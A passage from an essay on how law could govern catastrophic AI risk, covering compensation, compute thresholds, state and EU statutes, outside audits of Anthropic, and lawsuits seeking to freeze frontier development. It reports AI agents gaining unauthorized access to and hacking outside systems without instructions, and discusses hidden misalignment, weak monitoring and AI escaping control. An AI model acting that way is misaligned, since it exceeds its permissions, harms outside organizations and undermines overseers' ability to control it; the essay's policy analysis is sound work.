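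Soares would let developers pay partly with a share of the wealth their AI might create. The same commenter saw a loophole in this. A developer that planned to keep 10% of everything a superintelligence produces and leave 90% to humanity could offer 91% instead, and the extra 1% might be worth far more than $99 billion a year. That promise would count as full payment without making anyone richer or safer, and a developer that built a superintelligence might be powerful enough to break it.

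Refusing all such promises might block a project with a small risk and an excellent chance of making everyone rich. A sensible compromise would be to accept only compensation that people can sell or spend today. At the November price, a tenth of Anthropic's shares would be worth $150 billion, or about $19 for each person alive.

Libertarians also worry more generally that the scheme punishes companies for harm they haven't done, in amounts that officials choose. Anyone who dislikes an activity could invent a harm and demand payment for it, as a preacher might by claiming that his neighbors' sins will bring a hurricane on the city. Courts deal with such claims by demanding evidence of cause and effect, which works well for factory smoke and hurricanes. AI extinction is harder, because experts have described how it could happen but nobody has observed it. Developers have warned of the risk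 themselves, so it isn't just an outsider's invention, but their warnings don't justify letting officials set any price they like. The power to set that price would need the same checks as any other power over compute.

Some people wouldn't accept any payment. Another commenter would take a 16% risk of death for $1 million, but not for any amount once they had $50 million. This can be rational, because money is no use to someone who is dead, and a person who already has plenty gains little from more. The usual figure of $10 million for a life comes from what people accept for very small risks, so it doesn't imply that most people would take a 50% chance of dying for $5 million.

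If the payment requires everyone's agreement, one refusal would stop the project, just as it would under a property rule. If it doesn't, people who refuse get the money and the risk anyway. A compulsory payment would still be better than none, because it would make recklessness expensive and give people something for the danger they face, but it wouldn't show that they had agreed to that danger. Soares doesn't expect any country to adopt his insurance, and in practice he wants governments to agree on a worldwide halt to the work.

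## What must developers do before any harm occurs, and who can make them?

A bank checks a stranger's finances before lending to him, and may refuse, since it couldn't recover the money by suing someone with no assets. People exposed to a dangerous model have even better reason to want checks beforehand, because no developer could compensate them for the worst harms and they never agreed to take the risk.

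Before any harm occurs, a developer that couldn't pay for it afterwards should therefore investigate how dangerous its model is, secure the weights against theft, disclose what it finds, let outsiders check its claims, report incidents, and hold back when it can't show that going ahead is safe. Most of these duties go little further than what the law already requires of other companies that handle dangerous things, though the duty to hold back goes considerably further.

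### What ordinary care requires

American courts expect manufacturers to find out whether their products are dangerous. Clarence Borel installed insulation for 33 years and developed two diseases from asbestos. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held the asbestos companies to the knowledge of an expert and said that the more dangerous a product is, the more its maker must test it. A company therefore couldn't defend itself by saying it had never checked for dangers. An AI developer whose executives predict a catastrophe can hardly claim it had no reason to check.

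Ordinary care also requires developers to secure the weights. American law requires people who store dynamite to lock it up, since a thief might do more damage with it than the owner would. A thief who copies a weights file can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't get the copy back. Security therefore has to be in place before training produces anything worth stealing. A developer that plans to publish its weights gives up this protection, so it has to be surer of its tests.

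Ordinary law is much weaker on disclosure. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a woman the psychologist could easily have identified. Nobody warned her, and the patient killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim of a serious threat. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had said he would kill some child in the neighborhood if the county released him. The county released him, and he killed a five-year-old. The same court found no duty to warn the neighborhood, because he hadn't threatened any particular child.

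A danger to everyone resembles the second case, so negligence law might not require a warning when the most people need one. The court doubted that a general warning would have helped the parents. That reasoning doesn't apply very well to AI, because a government can act on a warning. But creating a duty to warn will probably require a statute.

Companies don't ordinarily have to let outsiders repeat their safety tests, but since the 1930s American law has made companies that sell shares to the public hire outside auditors. It does so because managers gain from flattering accounts and investors can't inspect the books. A developer likewise gains from flattering safety results, and the public can't inspect the model. Requiring incident reports is easier to justify, since they take little work and can warn other developers whose models may have the same flaw.

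Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover problems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and in July reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. In August, while assembling material to share with the evaluator METR, it found a fourth incident in transcripts its search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

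### When nobody can show that a model is safe

Ordinary care would sometimes require a developer to stop, because going ahead is careless if the expected harm plainly exceeds everything anyone could gain. But nobody can calculate the expected harm of frontier training with much confidence, so a duty to hold back needs a rule for acting under uncertainty.

The precautionary principle is the usual basis for requiring developers to act before any harm occurs. Under the mild version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This is enough to justify requiring testing, security and incident reports, which are cheap compared with a training run. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists and campaigners issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof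 on whoever wants to go ahead. Applied to AI, that would forbid developers to train a model until they had shown it to be safe, and nobody knows how to show that for models much more capable than today's.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including precautions, because precautions can be dangerous too. After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors and burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) that people then used less heating in cold weather, and that more people died as a result than died from the accident. Restricting AI could also cause deaths by delaying the discovery of drugs.

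Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) answers this kind of objection by limiting when the strong version applies. People should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only when they have no reliable probabilities, the riskier options could end in something unacceptable, and they care little about gaining more than the cautious option would give them. Frontier training meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on what a person stands to gain. A healthy person who would get a slightly better office assistant can easily do without it, but a woman with a year to live cares very much about a possible cure. Gardiner's principle therefore applies most clearly to a training run whose main purpose is to overtake a competitor, and less clearly to one that might cure her.

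Holding back also doesn't have to be permanent. A rule that specifies which test results would let the developer continue does much less damage than one that lets opponents keep asking for more evidence.

Some developers have voluntarily promised to hold back. Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include such a promise. In a list that appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complains that the policy's third version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and replied that Anthropic had taken many safety steps that cost it money. Anthropic later delayed a training run voluntarily. But even a sincere promise doesn't give the public a claim-right if the company can rewrite it whenever keeping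 it becomes expensive.

### Counting compute

A law that imposes these duties has to define who owes them, since a student training a spelling checker shouldn't have to file incident reports. Legislators have mostly used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the duties apply.

The rule of thumb from earlier, 6 × weights × tokens, gives a good estimate of the amount. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights in its largest version, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

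6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ operations and California's is 10²⁶, so this model is at nearly four times the European threshold and well below California's. Reaching the European threshold would cost roughly $37 million, and reaching California's about $370 million, at the price per chip in Anthropic's original deal with SpaceX and the chip speed assumed earlier. Very few organizations can spend that much on one model.

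Legislators use training compute as a proxy for risk because models trained with more of it have generally been able to do more, including more harmful things. A developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but can't test what a model can do until the model exists. A cloud provider's records can help an inspector check the figure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then using other evidence to decide what each developer has to do.

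### Where thresholds fail

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model five months after Llama 3.1. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for any one token, so only those count in the formula. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the European threshold and less than a tenth of what Meta used. Yet in DeepSeek's tests, V3 beat Llama 3.1 on most benchmarks.

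Developers keep finding savings like this. Researchers led by Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years, which would put it below California's threshold even though it would be just as dangerous. Lowering the threshold to keep pace would eventually extend the law to universities.

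The thresholds also don't count computation after training. A finished model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer, or if many copies work together. Llama 3.1 uses about 2 × 405 billion operations to generate each token. If copies of it generated 10 trillion tokens while working on a project, they would use about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of what training took.

Small specialised models are perhaps the most worrying gap. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code, using about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. As a precaution, its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Neither threshold would have required them to. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but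 President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the machine learning researcher Sara Hooker, concludes that compute thresholds in their current form are shortsighted and likely to fail. She is right about laws that treat every model below the threshold as safe. Her criticism is weaker against Heim and Koessler's use of a threshold as a first filter, provided that officials can also regulate dangerous models below it. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing "systemic risk", and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk.

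### What four laws require

| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers that put a general-purpose model with systemic risk on the EU market | Test the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it, report serious incidents without undue delay | Since August 2025; the Commission could enforce from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Since January 2026 |
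| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, and an independent audit every year | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

New York has already opened its register of developers, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

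The EU's maximum fine is far larger than California's or New York's. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, 3% would be about $2 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at that rate, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. New York's fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. State fines this small deter developers only if the developers also fear the publicity.

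California's law relies heavily on rules that developers write for themselves. A large developer must explain how it assesses catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally. But the law sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a developer can comply by writing an undemanding framework and following it. Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, which he says has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended this too, again citing flexibility.

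None of this requires a Californian developer to withhold a model. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed the prohibition. The European Commission has the strongest power of this kind, since it can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

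That power is designed for models on the European market. It is less clear what the Commission can do about a model that causes trouble while its developer is still testing it in California. The EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organizations, and legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies, according to a Euronews report summarized by Bot Mutiny, the site that published *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

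Congress could also replace the state laws. Anthropic gave it a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of them, and Mowshowitz judged the draft not clearly better than passing nothing. The federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks companies to commission outside safety checks but has no mandatory timeline or penalties (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026).

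### Can outsiders verify what a developer says?

A developer's duty to let outsiders check its claims does little good if they can't tell whether the claims are right. METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best public evidence on whether outsiders can tell.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals the company didn't intend. It claims, for instance, that the models probably can't do much harm covertly, and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed that argument for METR. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods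 would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

So METR could reach its own conclusion and publish criticism of a company that was about to sell shares. It had also said, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic's previous report didn't adequately support its conclusion. But the October review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it didn't. The reassuring part of the verdict also won't hold for long. If the models are safe mostly because they can't do enough harm, each more capable model needs a new argument.

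Anthropic has since announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give a METR team more access, much like an employee's. The update says evaluators need expertise and independence, which means they hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR earlier evaluated the model Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, which helps its independence, but METR (2026) discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

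Greater access created another difficulty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate safety reason, but it is also commercially convenient, and outsiders cannot tell how much each consideration counted.

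*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what readers of a public report can miss. In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had produced a significant speed-up, but of less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Both versions were accurate, but the private one would have been more useful to a regulator deciding whether to worry.

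Outsiders can therefore verify quite a lot, but for now only if the developer lets them in, and the public then has to trust the outsiders. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public purpose, may request an outside review of the risk report, but Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it hadn't done so. Starting in 2028, Illinois's audits won't depend on the developer's invitation, but their quality will still depend on the auditors, who may want the developer to hire them again.

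### Asking a court to stop development

Some people think no amount of checking is enough while developers keep building more capable models. On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies' AI agents have already broken into outside computer systems and done other harm without instructions. It quotes the executives' warnings at length and what Anthropic told investors about the limits of insurance.

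California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" and "unfair" business practices. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, so the statute lets private plaintiffs enforce laws they couldn't otherwise sue under. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves
- building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
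- deploying advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers
- deploying AI that could get out of its developers' control

The plaintiffs also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance. They want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than the best system each had on the day of the complaint. They seek a separate order to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

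The nonprofits must first establish that they have the right to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property through the practice they are challenging. The nonprofits say they had to move resources from other work to deal with AI risks. That may be enough, because in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the state's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a loss, as long as the organization hadn't spent it on the lawsuit.

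The plaintiffs then have to identify the law that each practice breaks. This is easiest for hacking, which is a crime, although the companies can reply that they never intended it. It is hardest for developing general intelligence, which no statute forbids. The companies may also cite *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), in which the same court said that judges can't use this law to condemn what the legislature has permitted. SB 53 regulates how developers report on frontier training, so perhaps it permits the training. The plaintiffs have a good answer, since the court in *Cel-Tech* distinguished permitting something from merely failing to prohibit it, and requiring developers to report on training doesn't amount to permitting it.

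Without a statute, the plaintiffs would have to rely mainly on the nuisance claim, and the judge would have to decide, as in the Illinois case about the chemical waste site, how probable a terrible harm must be before a court can act. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, thinks the plaintiffs have strong evidence of safety problems but a much harder case for this particular order. He objects that the complaint equates not fully understanding a system with being unable to control it, when nobody can predict aircraft or drugs perfectly either. His logic is fair, but regulators make manufacturers show that aircraft and drugs meet a standard before people use them, which is roughly what the plaintiffs say AI developers can't do.

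The order would also be hard to obey, because a new model might be better at translation, worse at chess and no different at hacking. A judge can punish a company for contempt only if it broke a clear instruction. A court that accepted the plaintiffs' evidence might well prefer a narrower order, such as one requiring secure testing environments and outside inspection.

No defendant had filed a response by the day after the complaint, and Meta had declined to comment. *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026), a November 18 report by Australasian Lawyer, mentions no reply or ruling.

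A state has an easier route, because its attorney general doesn't have to show a loss of money. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT and asked the court to declare ChatGPT's distribution in the state a public nuisance, as EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* describes. In September it asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in November, but Bot Mutiny relays a Reuters report that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had added safeguards. If the report is correct, Florida's pending request may have achieved more than any of the four statutes.

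Developers that agree to slow down together risk antitrust suits. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a suit alleging that the companies coordinated a slowdown at their paying subscribers' expense. Antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to offer customers less, and a safety pause can look like such an agreement. A legislature could solve this problem by ordering all of them to slow down, because they would then be obeying a statute rather than coordinating with each other.

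### A ban from Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). The bill hasn't become law.

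As that title suggests, critics think the list of precursors would cover systems people already use. If legislators ban only superintelligence, the law might not apply until it is too late to enforce it. Banning the steps toward it would also ban some useful products. A licensing rule for the most capable new models would be less drastic, because officials could approve models whose developers produced good evidence.

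Casar has called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. It targets the process that many researchers fear most, but it would need a careful definition. Claude already "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic, according to Calvin's list. Much current work falls between an engineer asking a model to fix some code, which clearly isn't self-improvement, and a model planning, running and judging its own experiments, which clearly is.

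Congress is nevertheless better placed than a San Francisco judge to stop development. It can cover every American developer, hear from patients as well as companies, pay for inspectors and change rules that don't work. The Democrats who won both houses in November have stressed the need for regulation, and President Trump has mostly let companies police themselves but "has expressed openness to more guardrails", according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Any bill they pass before 2029 will need his signature or enough votes to override his veto.

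### Do governments have a duty to act?

So far governments have treated AI safety laws as optional. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law obliges governments to act. They first argue that the right to life in human rights treaties requires states to protect people's lives as well as to refrain from killing. They then argue that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and extends beyond the environment to threats to human existence. If both points are right, a state can't justify doing nothing by saying that experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

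The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main civil rights treaty, said in 2018 that states must protect life against reasonably foreseeable threats, including threats from companies. It added that this duty covers activities on a state's territory that foreseeably endanger people elsewhere. On that reading, the United States has some duty to protect people in Lisbon from AI development on its territory that foreseeably threatens their lives.

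The second point is more doubtful. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeals body declined to decide whether the precautionary principle was general international law, and in 2011 a chamber of the international court for the law of the sea found only a trend toward making it so. Druzin and colleagues accept that the principle's exact legal meaning remains disputed. They may not need the principle, though, because it is hard for a government to call the threat unforeseeable when the chief executives of several leading developers have publicly warned of a catastrophe.

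Even a firm duty would leave governments free to choose how to meet it. Druzin and his co-authors complain that the EU's AI Act doesn't directly address extinction. The code of practice that the Commission published under the Act in July 2025 partly does, because developers that sign it have to assess the risk of losing control of their models. A court would have to decide whether that is enough, and courts usually give governments wide discretion on such matters.

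Someone in Lisbon who wanted to enforce the duty against the United States would have nowhere to bring a case. The US ratified the civil rights treaty in 1992 but declared that people can't rely on it directly in American courts, and it never accepted the procedure for individual complaints to the committee. The European Court of Human Rights wouldn't help either. In 2024 it rejected a climate change case that six young Portuguese people had brought against Portugal and 32 other countries, partly because those 32 had no jurisdiction over people living in Portugal. Portugal owes its own residents protection and could press the European Commission to recall a dangerous model from the European market, but the model could still kill people in Lisbon without being on sale there.
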